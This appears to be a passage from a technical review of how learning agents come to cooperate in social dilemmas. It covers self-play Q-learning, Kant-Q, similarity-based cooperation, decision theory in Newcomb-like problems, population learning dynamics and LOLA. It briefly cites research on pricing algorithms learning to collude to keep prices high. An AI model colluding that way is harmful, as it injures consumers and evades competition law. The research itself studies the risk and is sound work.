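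These imagined members meet partners whose behaviour doesn't depend on which action the member plays. The link therefore applies to the independent gradient, which corresponds to action-level selection with r = 0. The same natural-gradient method gives selection with assortment when applied to the other two gradients. In the donation game, the log-odds of cooperating change at a rate of −1 under the independent gradient, 3r − 1 under the gradient that depends on r, and 2 under the shared-policy gradient. After three units of time, a policy that starts at p = 1/2 cooperates 5% of the time under the first, 82% under the second if r = 1/2, and 99.8% under the third.

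Bouteiller and colleagues limit their model to single-round games between random pairs. In a neural network that plays longer games, the same weights affect behaviour in many situations, so a change that increases payoff in one situation can alter what the agent does in another. The replicator equation does not represent this effect.

Ordinary policy gradients also treat equally good options differently. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* notes that the replicator equation keeps the ratio between such options constant, while the ordinary softmax gradient does not. Suppose a program chooses among tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation, and a worse strategy, and the first two earn the same. As these two displace the worse strategy, the gradient raises the score of the more common one faster, so its lead grows. In evolution, only chance would change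 the ratio between them.

### Payoffs that depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies cases in which rewards depend directly on an agent's policy as well as on its actions. For example, a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively might get better results on the careful days. But if other drivers learn that self-driving cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often, and the careful policy then does worse than the random trials suggested.

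In Newcomb's problem, a predictor knows an agent's policy and decides whether to put 10 in a closed box. The agent can take only this box or also take an open box containing 5. In Bell and colleagues' version, the probability p that the closed box is full equals the probability that the agent takes only that box. Taking both boxes earns 5 more whatever the closed box contains, but the policy's expected payoff is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes only the closed box. Apart from a fixed payment of 5, this is a donation game against a copy with b = 10 and c = 5, so the independent gradient is −5 and the shared-policy gradient is +5.

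Bell and colleagues analysed learners that estimate the value of each action and come to choose only those with the highest value. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, every action it takes must be the best one given that policy. In a symmetric game against a partner with the same policy, the two copies are therefore in a Nash equilibrium. So these learners can settle only on defection in a single round of the donation game, and only on taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In some environments they never settle on a policy.

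The result doesn't cover learners that assign values to whole policies. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work usually showed that these learners converge to the best-performing policy among those they consider. An evolution strategy also evaluates whole policies when each perturbed policy plays itself.

### How self-play can reach cooperation with own rewards

Copies that learn only from their own rewards can still learn to cooperate if the game is repeated. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves this for Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. Both players use the same table and remember the previous round. The researchers were concerned that firms' pricing programs might learn to keep prices high.

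The donation game with a discount factor of 0.8 (the weight of the next round relative to the current one) shows how the proof works. Both copies start by defecting, but the table contains optimistic estimates for actions they haven't tried. It gives cooperation a value of 2 after mutual defection and 6 after mutual cooperation. The copies then go through three stages:

1. They keep defecting and earn nothing, so the estimated value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards zero. When it drops below 2, both switch to cooperating in this situation.
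2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating and defecting. The estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 4.4.
3. When that value drops below 6, they start to cooperate after mutual cooperation too. They now follow win-stay, lose-shift and cooperate in every round.

If the copies never explore, they always take the same action, so neither finds out what it would earn by defecting alone. However, the starting value of cooperating must be between 0 and 4.4 after mutual defection and between 4.4 and 10 after mutual cooperation.

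When the copies explore, one sometimes defects while the other cooperates, and the defector earns 3 instead of 2. Without memory, this gain rules out a cooperative equilibrium. With memory, the retaliation in win-stay, lose-shift makes a lone defection unprofitable if the discount factor is above 1/2. So the copies reach cooperation through self-play, and retaliation keeps them there.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that cooperation remains very likely if the copies explore rarely and learn in small steps. In their simulations, no run reached cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2. Neural networks that first played a random opponent and then themselves also learned win-stay, lose-shift. The proof requires self-play, although Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners cooperated most of the time.

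### Learning only from matched actions

Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, changed Q-learning so that it leads to cooperation even in a single round. After each round, an agent sees its own reward and whether all agents took the same action, and it updates its estimate for that action only if they did. In the donation game, it learns that cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 0, because it ignores rounds in which one agent exploits the other.

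Each update is based on what an agent would earn if everyone did the same. The other agents affect when an agent learns, but not what it learns on average, so the problem reduces to ordinary Q-learning by a single agent. Bharadwaj and colleagues proved that in symmetric games all agents' Q-tables converge to the same values, provided every action is matched often enough and the learning steps shrink suitably. The agents then follow the policy that each would most like everyone to follow, which the economist John Roemer calls a simple Kantian equilibrium. However, if two actions are equally good, the agents may keep choosing different ones.

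The first test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of 3 and mutual defection gave each a reward of 1. The agents started with different random tables and explored independently. In all five runs, Kant-Q agents learned to always cooperate, while ordinary Q-learners learned to always defect. Q-learners trained on the average of both agents' rewards also cooperated, as expected when each action is credited with the partner's reward.

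The second test was a fishery with 5 to 200 agents. The lake holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent, and the fish left after each monthly harvest double, up to this limit. The best common policy takes 10 tons per agent from a full lake each month, or 120 tons in a year.

| Method | Agents | Months survived | Catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 5 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5 | 5.4 | 50 |
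| Ordinary Q-learning | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Q-learning on the average reward | 5 | 12 | 113 |
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 200 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 200 | 1 | 20 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 200 | 1 | 20 |
| Q-learning on the average reward | 200 | 1 | 20 |

The average-reward figures are for an exploration rate of 10%, which worked best with five agents. Those five agents shared the catch unequally, since the average reward depends only on the total catch. With 200 agents, the fish in the lake lasted 5.4 months at the best exploration rate.

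Kant-Q needed shared exploration because agents that explore independently almost never choose the same catch. Each agent had eight possible catches and explored half the time. Five agents would match on a catch that none of them preferred about once in a million visits, and training lasted a million steps. With shared exploration, all agents use the same seed to choose random actions, so they match in every step.

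This weakens the comparison with ordinary Q-learning, which had to explore independently. If ordinary Q-learners had used the shared seed, they would have made the same updates as Kant-Q, because every step would have been a match. The fishery results therefore show how powerful shared randomness is (the case m = 1), and the prisoner's dilemma is better evidence for the matching rule.

Kant-Q also evaluates only cases in which everyone takes the same action. In the game Rubinstein suggested, two agents earn something only if one chooses A and the other chooses B, so Kant-Q agents assign both actions a value of zero. Copies that follow the shared-policy gradient learn to choose A and B with equal probability and earn 0.75 each on average, like Kantians who imagine their partner using the same probabilities.

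Kant-Q also cannot learn tit-for-tat, which tells the two agents to take different actions after only one of them has defected. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the main open problem as learning which policy everyone should follow, rather than which action everyone should take.

In practice, Kant-Q also has no built-in defence against agents that don't use it. If a partner always defects, the two never both cooperate, so the Kant-Q agent's estimate for cooperating stays at its random starting value. In the donation game, where mutual defection earns nothing, any positive starting value leads the agent to keep cooperating with the defector. In the prisoner's dilemma that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, mutual defection earns 1 per round, so the agent would learn to defect. So whether a defector can exploit a Kant-Q agent depends on how the payoff for mutual defection compares with an arbitrary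 starting value.

### Cooperating only with similar policies

Agents could protect themselves by cooperating only with policies similar to their own. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied agents that see a single noisy number measuring how different their two policies are.

In the simplest example, each agent sees a number equal to the difference between the two agents' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. It cooperates if the number is no higher than its own threshold. The payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. An agent that lowers its threshold to 0.9 cooperates only 80% of the time, which raises its expected payoff by 0.2. But the change also increases the number its partner sees, so the partner cooperates only 90% of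 the time, which lowers the agent's expected payoff by 0.3.

The partner's cooperation falls by half as much as the agent's own, so the partner's responsiveness (ρ) is 1/2. Cooperating benefits the agent because ρb > c. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues found that b must be at least 2 for such an equilibrium, which is the same condition. An agent can therefore have a selfish reason to cooperate even if its gradient holds the partner's policy fixed, because that policy responds to similarity.

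However, agents may not find this equilibrium by themselves, because the best reply to a partner that ignores similarity is to defect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained two neural networks in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, with each repeatedly learning the best reply to the other. In 26 runs without preparation, the networks never reached cooperation. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well both against a copy of itself and against random policies. The training against copies used the shared-policy gradient. The networks then reached partial cooperation in 26 of these 28 runs. Their average payoff was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection.

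The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparation but partly unlearned this when they trained against each other. The method also relies on a credible measure of similarity. If a defector could fake a low difference, it would receive help from everyone, like the mimics that exploit a secret handshake.

### Do evolved agents choose for all their copies?

Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Under causal decision theory, the agent takes the copy's choice as given and chooses the act with the best effects, so it defects. This corresponds to the independent gradient. Under functional decision theory, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the decision procedure it shares with its copy, so it cooperates. This corresponds to the shared-policy gradient, and Bharadwaj and colleagues note the similarity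 to Kant-Q.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about its payoff. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argues that an agent that repeats what has worked well ends up following this theory. Copies that learn this way won't necessarily cooperate. Cooperating earned 2 more than defecting if they explored together, but 1 less on average if they explored independently, in which case defecting is the better news.

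How a designer calculates rewards can also matter. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an overseer that scores an agent's actions. If the overseer sees only the action, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent does. In the donation game against a copy, an evidential overseer would score cooperation at 2 and defection at 0, while a causal overseer would always score cooperation 1 lower than defection. If the overseer sees the final payoff, the agent's decision theory determines what the agent does.

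Some people argue informally that evolution favours agents that decide as functional decision theory recommends. Selection depends on how a policy performs over a lifetime and across everyone who carries it, so evolved agents should act as they would have committed to acting from the start. Revenge, for example, leaves the avenger worse off and can't undo the harm, but a known tendency to take revenge may prevent the harm in the first place. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explores more formally how the behaviour of such agents differs from what causal and evidential decision theory recommend.

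The informal argument is right that selection can favour acts that lower an agent's payoff when considered alone, but it is wrong about which copies matter. Selection depends on how often partners share the latest change to the policy, not on how much of the older policy they share. When everyone follows a policy of always cooperating, every agent's partner is a copy, but rare defectors still spread if r is below 1/3.

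For the same reason, two organisms that make decisions the same way but have different genes would count as copies under functional decision theory, but not under selection. When policies are hidden, selection favours agents that behave like *Homo moralis* with κ = r. These agents choose entirely as if the other agent will make the same choice only if r = 1.

The argument is stronger when agents can see each other's policies. A tendency to take revenge deters only those who know about it, and agents can cooperate fully with their own type only if they can reliably recognise it.

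## Populations of gradient learners

In a population of gradient learners, each agent has its own policy and follows its own gradient. In a single round of the donation game, they all learn to defect. In a repeated game, they would all earn more if they found a reciprocal strategy such as tit-for-tat. Two learners rarely find one, but large populations sometimes do if their members differ enough.

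### Two learners on their own

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used REINFORCE to train pairs of agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasted 20 rounds on average. Each agent saw both moves of the previous round and learned how often to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes. It could have learned tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift or grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Each agent received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and the researchers varied the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. To make cooperation easier, they started each game as if both agents had just cooperated. Cooperation still emerged reliably only when the payoff for defecting on a cooperator was 0.5, which is less than the payoff for mutual cooperation, so the game was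 no longer a prisoner's dilemma. People often learn to cooperate in repeated games with similar payoffs and lengths.

Reciprocity often does spread in evolutionary models. Lerer and Peysakhovich attribute the difference to who meets whom. Rare tit-for-tat mutants can spread among defectors because they sometimes meet each other, but a learner in a fixed pair has only one partner. If it moves towards tit-for-tat while that partner defects, no one rewards the change.

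Lerer and Peysakhovich conclude that the evolutionary argument can't apply to learning. This is convincing for a fixed pair of learners, but a population can contain reciprocators from the start, and they can meet each other.

### When it pays to cooperate more

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied populations of gradient learners whose policies have only two adjustable numbers. An agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and with probability q after its partner defected. The difference, d = p − q, is its degree of reciprocity. Tit-for-tat has d = 1. Always-defect and always-cooperate both have d = 0, because neither reacts to the partner.

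Suppose that an agent cooperates in a share x of the rounds of a very long game, and that its partner has the values p′, q′ and d′. The partner cooperates with probability q′ after a defection and with a probability higher by d′ after a cooperation, so it cooperates in a share q′ + d′x of the rounds. The agent's average payoff per round is then

b(q′ + d′x) − cx = bq′ + (bd′ − c)x.

This rises with x if bd′ > c, so a player benefits from cooperating more if the partner's degree of reciprocity, d′, is above c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a partner with p′ = 0.9 and q′ = 0.3 has d′ = 0.6, so the player gives up 1 for each extra act of cooperation and gets back 1.8. The condition is the same in the negotiation models, where giving more help is beneficial if ρb > c.

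The agent's own degree of reciprocity doesn't appear in the condition. An agent has a reason to cooperate when its partner reciprocates, but its gradient doesn't include any benefit from being a reciprocator itself. Most initial policies also aren't reciprocal enough. If c/b = 1/2 and p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, d is above 1/2 only one time in eight. This helps explain why pairs fail, since each learner usually has a partner that isn't worth cooperating with.

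An agent uses p only after its partner has cooperated and q only after its partner has defected. The gradient with respect to p is therefore proportional to how often the partner cooperates, and the gradient with respect to q to how often it defects. In a large population, agents among defectors quickly learn to stop forgiving but learn almost nothing about how to respond to cooperation.

### Fast and slow learners

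Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with b = 1 and c = 1/2. The starting policies were spread evenly over all combinations of p and q. In each step, every agent played everyone and then moved its p and q along the gradient of its average payoff. Both stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small rate of mistakes.

An agent's learning rate determines how far it moves in each step. When all agents had a rate of 0.2, the population ended in always-defect. When their rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population ended close to generous tit-for-tat, with p near 1 and q near 1/2. Two agents that play this strategy earn 0.499 each per round, almost the maximum, while two defectors earn 0.0005 each.

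Cooperation collapses at first in both populations. The average d is zero at the start, so every agent gains by cooperating less, and both p and q fall. During this collapse, p falls at least half as fast as q and at most twice as fast. In the first step, a tit-for-tat player with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers its p by about 0.03, while one with a rate of 0.01 lowers it by less than 0.002.

By the time the slow learners have changed much, most of the fast ones are already defecting. The slow learners' p then changes little, because their partners rarely cooperate. If everyone else defects, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that started with a high p therefore end up playing tit-for-tat, since they stop forgiving defection but still return cooperation.

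Eventually q is at its minimum for every agent, and the values of p decide what happens next. At this point, the population with equal learning rates has the higher average p, but the population with varied rates has the higher maximum. The maximum matters more, because strong reciprocators benefit greatly from meeting each other. When nobody forgives, cooperation starts only by accident, but two agents with a high p can keep it going for many rounds. With the payoffs in the simulation, a partner with degree of reciprocity s changes the p-gradient of an agent with degree d in proportion to

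(1 + s)(s − 1/2) / (1 − ds)².

For an agent with d = 0.9, this is about 21 if the partner also has d = 0.9, and −0.5 if the partner always defects. One strong reciprocator outweighs 42 defectors, so strong reciprocators gain from cooperating more even when they are rare. For an agent that always defects, the same two partners give 0.76 and −0.5, so defectors also gain from cooperating more once there are enough reciprocators.

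Wolfe and Plotkin tested whether differences in learning rate matter only during the collapse. When forgiveness reached its minimum in the population with varied rates, they switched everyone to the same low rate, and the population still reached generous tit-for-tat. When they gave the other population varied rates at the same stage, it still ended in always-defect.

They also proved that some distributions of p lead to tit-for-tat and others to always-defect, but their conditions don't cover the distributions in between. If the p-gradient of an unconditional defector is positive, everyone's is, and the population moves to tit-for-tat as long as q stays at its minimum. For a mixture of defectors and reciprocators with d = 0.9, this requires about 40% reciprocators. A second condition guarantees always-defect. Neither population met either condition when it first reached the unforgiving stage,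 and the one that ended up cooperating left this stage before the first condition held. The evidence that varied learning rates lead to cooperation therefore comes mainly from the simulations.

### How long the cooperation lasts

Forgiveness rises as long as partners' degree of reciprocity, d, is above c/b. More forgiveness lowers d, so forgiveness stops rising when d reaches c/b, which happens at q = 1/2 in the simulation. Every strategy earns the same against a population at this point, so the gradient is zero. A population that changes by imitation could drift away from such a point, but learners that follow an exact gradient stay there.

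This balance is delicate. If all agents become slightly more forgiving, their d falls below c/b, and everyone gains by cooperating less. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population of identical agents with equal learning rates then never returns to generous tit-for-tat, provided the learning rate isn't too high. They also randomly disturbed populations of 250 agents, 500 times with equal rates and 500 times with varied rates. No agent returned to the maximum p in any run with equal rates, but all agents did in every run with varied rates, because the slow learners again kept a high p while the others defected.

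Cooperation in these simulations also depends on the payoffs, becoming more common as b/c rises. Populations with more varied learning rates can sustain it at a lower b/c, but at some ratios no amount of variation is enough. The outcomes are mixed in groups of 10 agents but almost fully predictable in populations of 1,000.

Slow learners can only preserve reciprocity that already exists, so varied learning rates change nothing if everyone starts as a defector. In evolution, mutation keeps supplying new variants, and random noise can do something similar for learners. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a little noise to each update, a population with equal learning rates also moved close to generous tit-for-tat. Two noisy learners on their own still ended in mutual defection.

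### Meeting one partner at a time

An earlier study found that a large population can learn to cooperate when fixed pairs do not. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 learners with the same learning rate. In one set of runs, each agent kept the same partner throughout. In another, all agents changed partners at random after each encounter. Each encounter was a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 10,000 rounds on average, after which both agents took one small step along their gradients. The payoff per round was 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The average payoff ended slightly above 1 with fixed partners and reached 3 with changing partners.

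Events followed much the same sequence as in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations. Most agents first moved towards defection, but some stayed near tit-for-tat. Once defection was common, these reciprocators gained by cooperating and forgiving more, and their partners learned that they did better by cooperating. When pairs are fixed, a reciprocator can teach only one partner, and most pairs contain no reciprocator.

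Here too, starting policies matter more than starting levels of cooperation. A pair of unconditional cooperators and a pair of tit-for-tat players cooperate equally often at the start, but the unconditional cooperators learn to defect while the tit-for-tat players keep cooperating. A population of only defectors never learns to cooperate, however often its members change partners.

It is less clear why McAvoy and colleagues got cooperation with equal learning rates when Wolfe and Plotkin didn't. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the difference to the brief encounters. An agent that learns from one partner at a time gets a somewhat random gradient, which could preserve variety in the same way as noise. But McAvoy and colleagues' equation for an infinite population also leads to nearly full cooperation, even though each policy in it moves along its average gradient and chance has almost no effect.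 The two papers use different payoffs, and McAvoy and colleagues' main simulations start with more agents near the extremes of p and q, including tit-for-tat. So their population may have cooperated partly because it started with more reciprocators.

Even with random encounters, the large populations learned to take turns in a version of the dilemma where two agents earn 4 on average by taking turns defecting on each other and only 3 by always cooperating. But in some games, agents need a stable partner. Suppose two agents earn 3 and 2 if one insists and the other gives way, 1 each if both insist, and nothing if both give way. Fixed pairs soon settle who gives way, while agents who keep meeting new partners have trouble coordinating their roles.

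More partners can also make cooperation harder. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 agents on networks and let each play only with its neighbours. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of values. Mutual defection was more common on networks with more links and shorter paths between agents. In most randomly wired networks where the average path was shorter than 2.5 links, more than 80% of games ended in mutual defection.

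Son and colleagues set up encounters differently from McAvoy and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. McAvoy and colleagues' agents played thousands of rounds before changing partners, so retaliation had time to work. Son and colleagues' agents were matched with a random neighbour and saw only that neighbour's last move. The more neighbours an agent has, the less likely its next partner is the one it just exploited.

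### Which policies action learners can sustain

The policies described so far change gradually, so an agent can learn to forgive half the time. A Q-learner, except when exploring, always takes the action with the higher estimated value, so it can't learn generous tit-for-tat. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out which policies two Q-learners can sustain in the repeated donation game when they remember only the previous round. A policy passes their test if, when both agents follow it, every action it prescribes is worth strictly more than the alternative. Learning then returns the agents to the policy after a small disturbance.

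The discount factor δ plays the same role here as the probability of another round. When exploration is very rare, grim trigger is stable if δ > c/b, which is also the condition for tit-for-tat to resist defectors in evolution. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable if δ > c/(b − c), which is also the condition for it to resist defectors.

Exploration changes these conditions, and the last column of the table shows the new ones for b = 3 and c = 1 when agents choose at random 10% of the time.

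| Policy of both agents | Stable with very rare exploration if | Stable with 10% exploration if |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | always | always |
| Grim trigger | δ > c/b | δ is between 0.39 and 0.97 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | δ > c/(b − c) | δ > 0.65 |
| Tit-for-tat | never | never |
| Always-cooperate | never | never |

Grim trigger fails at very high discount factors because patient agents want to get out of mutual defection. If one of them cooperates just when the other happens to explore, they return to mutual cooperation. When future payoffs matter enough, this chance is worth losing c, and the agents stop punishing. Win-stay, lose-shift doesn't have this problem, since it returns to cooperation on its own, but it fails when agents explore too much. In this example, no discount factor is high enough to sustain it above an exploration rate of about 23%.

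Tit-for-tat is never stable because it gives its partner no incentive to use tit-for-tat. Against it, cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by c now and raises it by b in the next round, whatever happened before. If δb > c, the partner does best by always cooperating, even after a defection, so it learns to stop retaliating. If δb < c, it does best by always defecting. A learner discovers this through exploration, which produces the situations in which tit-for-tat would retaliate. In evolution without mistakes, by contrast, tit-for-tat declines only by chance.

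A stable policy isn't necessarily one that agents will reach, since always-defect is stable too. In Geng and colleagues' simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.999, agents that started as defectors learned win-stay, lose-shift. They stopped defecting because they learned from small samples of play, which made their value estimates fluctuate. These fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of interactions in each sample. In a stag hunt, agents with smaller samples also moved from defection to cooperation sooner. In these games, a more accurate estimate of the gradient can therefore keep agents defecting.

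Cooperation can also be stable among agents that rarely meet the same partner twice, if they can see each other's reputations. Geng and colleagues considered agents that always defect against partners with a bad reputation. These agents do better by cooperating with partners who have a good reputation if δ times the probability of seeing a partner's reputation is above c/b.

### Learning which strategy to use

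Agents can also learn by choosing among complete strategies. Geng and colleagues gave a population 100 strategies, each with its own p and q. Four were close to always-defect, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and the opposite of tit-for-tat, which defects after cooperation and cooperates after defection. The other 96 were random. Agents increasingly chose strategies that earned more than average against the current population, following the replicator equation.

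With b = 5 and c = 1, the most common strategy was first always-defect, then tit-for-tat, and then a generous version of tit-for-tat with p = 0.99 and q = 0.24. The generous strategy has d = 0.75, far above c/b = 0.2, so strategies that cooperate more do better against it, and unconditional cooperators spread. Unconditional cooperators have d = 0, so less cooperative strategies do better against them. The opposite of tit-for-tat earns about 4.9 per round from an unconditional cooperator, while two unconditional cooperators earn about 4 each. But the opposite of tit-for-tat earns only 2.4 from the generous strategy, which earns 3.8 from its own kind. The generous strategy therefore returns when the unconditional cooperators decline, and the cycle starts again.

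Cooperation stays close to 100% throughout the cycle. Evolution without mistakes also produced cycles, but those populations defected much of the time. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners follow the same path from defection to generosity and then stabilize. They change p and q in small steps, so their forgiveness can stop increasing near the point where more cooperation no longer increases their payoff. Agents that choose from a list can switch directly to a very different strategy.

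### Cooperation that reflects too little exploration

Q-learners sometimes appear to cooperate even in a single round of the donation game, where defecting always yields a higher payoff. Geng and colleagues showed that this can happen if two agents start with the same optimistic estimates and explore at a rate below 1 − √(c/b), which is 42% for b = 3 and c = 1.

While both agents prefer cooperation, they rarely defect, so they rarely update their estimate of what defecting earns. When that estimate eventually rises above the estimate for cooperation, both switch to defecting. Each then faces mostly defection, so the estimated value of defecting falls quickly. The estimate for cooperation hardly changes because they rarely cooperate, so they soon switch back. At an exploration rate of 10%, they prefer cooperation about 97% of the time.

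The agents keep cooperating, although either would earn 1 more by defecting at any moment, because neither explores enough to learn this. Geng and colleagues therefore distinguish this behaviour from cooperation that reciprocity makes profitable. A high rate of cooperation in a simulation isn't enough to tell the two apart, but one can do so by raising the exploration rate or by calculating what an agent would earn by defecting while its partner's policy stays the same.

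### Keeping and leaving partners

Agents can learn to cooperate without reciprocity in their policies if their actions affect whom they meet. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, each agent cooperates with a fixed probability, whatever its partner did. Two agents stay together if both cooperated. Otherwise, the learner draws a new partner at random. The payoffs are those of the donation game, with c added for each player.

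Suppose the agents play two rounds, and their probabilities of cooperating have mean μ and variance V. A learner's first partner cooperates with some probability Y. If the learner cooperates, it keeps this partner with probability Y and otherwise gets a new one, who cooperates with probability μ on average. The chance that its second-round partner cooperates is therefore the average of Y² + (1 − Y)μ, which equals μ + V. If the learner defects, the chance is only μ.

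Cooperating in the first round thus costs c and brings bV in the second. Cooperating in the second round costs c and brings nothing, because the game is over. Adding up both rounds, the gradient favours cooperation if

bV > 2c.

The rule for keeping partners creates assortment. If we group the learners by their first move, Bergstrom's index of assortativity is zero in the first round and V in the second, or V/2 on average. The condition is then Hamilton's rule, rb > c, with r = V/2. If all agents cooperate equally often, V is zero and choosing partners has no benefit, since a new partner is as likely to cooperate as the old one.

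For two rounds, the paper's formula bV > 2c requires b > 8c, which is stricter than the necessary condition it gives, b > 4c. This is because the variance V of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, which it reaches when half the agents always cooperate and half never do. The usual example with b = 3 and c = 1 does not meet this condition. Longer games make it easier to meet because cooperators have more time to benefit from a good partner.

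The simulations used b = 3 and c = 0.1, so the variance V had to be above 0.067 for the average gradient to favour cooperation. In the main runs, V started at only 0.05, so the gradient initially favoured defection. Yet the population of 1,000 agents split into cooperators and defectors, so randomness in learning must have raised V above the threshold. The paper demonstrates this effect in a population where every agent starts by cooperating half the time. At a low learning rate, the agents stay similar and stop cooperating. At a higher rate, random differences between them grow faster, and a group of cooperators forms.

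Partner choice can't lead to full cooperation in this model, because the variance shrinks as everyone comes to cooperate, just as assortment did among Bergstrom's labelled agents. The paper proves that a population following its average gradient stops short of full cooperation. Keeping a partner only after mutual defection works equally well over two rounds, because it keeps defectors paired with each other.

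When agents learn whom to choose, more information about partners can reduce cooperation. In a second experiment by Son and colleagues, agents chose their partners from the whole population. Agents that saw a partner's last move but not its identity cooperated at about the same rate as agents that saw longer records. When they could also identify the partner, mutual cooperation fell below 30%, because defectors learned to pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliate. With records of 5 or 10 moves, mutual cooperation was above 50% even when agents could identify their partners.

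## Agents that take account of each other's learning

A co-player that learns will respond to a change in an agent's policy, though with a delay. If the agent starts to return cooperation, its partner earns more by cooperating and learns to do it more often. Learning can therefore produce the responsiveness (ρ) that evolutionary models of negotiation and repeated games build into an inherited rule. Ordinary gradient learners continually change each other's policies in this way, but each computes its gradient as if its partner's policy were fixed, which leaves out its own effect on what the partner learns. A learning-aware agent includes that effect in its gradient.

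### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method of this kind, known as LOLA. Suppose two agents have policies with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and earn V₁ and V₂. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the partner has taken one more learning step. It assumes that the partner is a naive learner, meaning one that follows the independent gradient. The step is then Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the partner's learning rate. When steps are small, the LOLA gradient is

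∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) · (∂V₁/∂θ₂).

The first term is the independent gradient. In the second term, η times the mixed derivative is how far the partner's next step shifts when agent 1 changes its policy by one unit, and the last factor is how much agent 1's payoff changes per unit of that shift. The shift corresponds to ρ, so the gradient has the form s + ρp. A mutant's gain has the same form when its partner responds to its altruism weight.

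The mixed derivative is positive when actions are strategic complements and negative when they are substitutes, so LOLA should push behaviour in the same directions as selection on visible altruism weights. The joint project confirms this. With η = 1/2, one learning step takes a selfish partner exactly to its best reply, and two LOLA learners settle on contributing 0.909 each if contributions are complements (k = 0.5) and 0.316 if they are substitutes (k = −0.5). Selfish agents would contribute 0.667 and 0.400, and selection on weights leads strangers to contribute 1.000 and 0.333. LOLA does not reach the last two values because it assumes that its partner responds as a selfish agent would, when the partner is also a LOLA learner. *COLA* (2022) describes such learners as "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without having to adapt to being shaped.

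In a single round of the donation game, nothing an agent does changes what its partner gains by defecting, so the mixed derivative is zero and two LOLA learners defect, just as other learners do.

### Tit-for-tat out of self-interest

In a repeated game, an agent's policy determines whether its partner gains by cooperating. Foerster and colleagues used a repeated donation game in which a cooperator gives up c = 1 to give its partner b = 2, and subtracted 2 from every payoff. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects, and the partner cooperates in half of the rounds regardless of what the agent does. An ordinary learner lowers p and q equally, because the gradient of its average payoff per round is −0.5 for each.

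The partner gains 2(p − q) − 1 per extra act of cooperation. This gain rises with p and falls with q. If p = q and the partner's learning rate is 0.2, the extra term adds 0.8 to the gradient for p and subtracts 0.8 from the gradient for q. The total gradients are +0.3 for p and −1.3 for q, so the agent learns to return cooperation and stop forgiving defection, moving towards tit-for-tat.

In 50 training runs with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for naive learners. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers, who had only seen independent learners defect. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner with each other. With the 2 added back, each agent earned the following per round:

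| | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| LOLA learner | 0.72 | 0.96 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever rule its partner uses, so choosing between these two learning rules is no longer a dilemma. An agent that went a step further and assumed its partner used LOLA earned 0.83 against a LOLA learner, less than the 0.96 it would have earned with plain LOLA.

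LOLA requires the partner's payoffs and weights, which a real agent rarely knows. In a grid game where each player can take its own coins or take the other player's coins at that player's expense, LOLA learners took their own about 80% of the time. When they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%.

### Populations of LOLA learners

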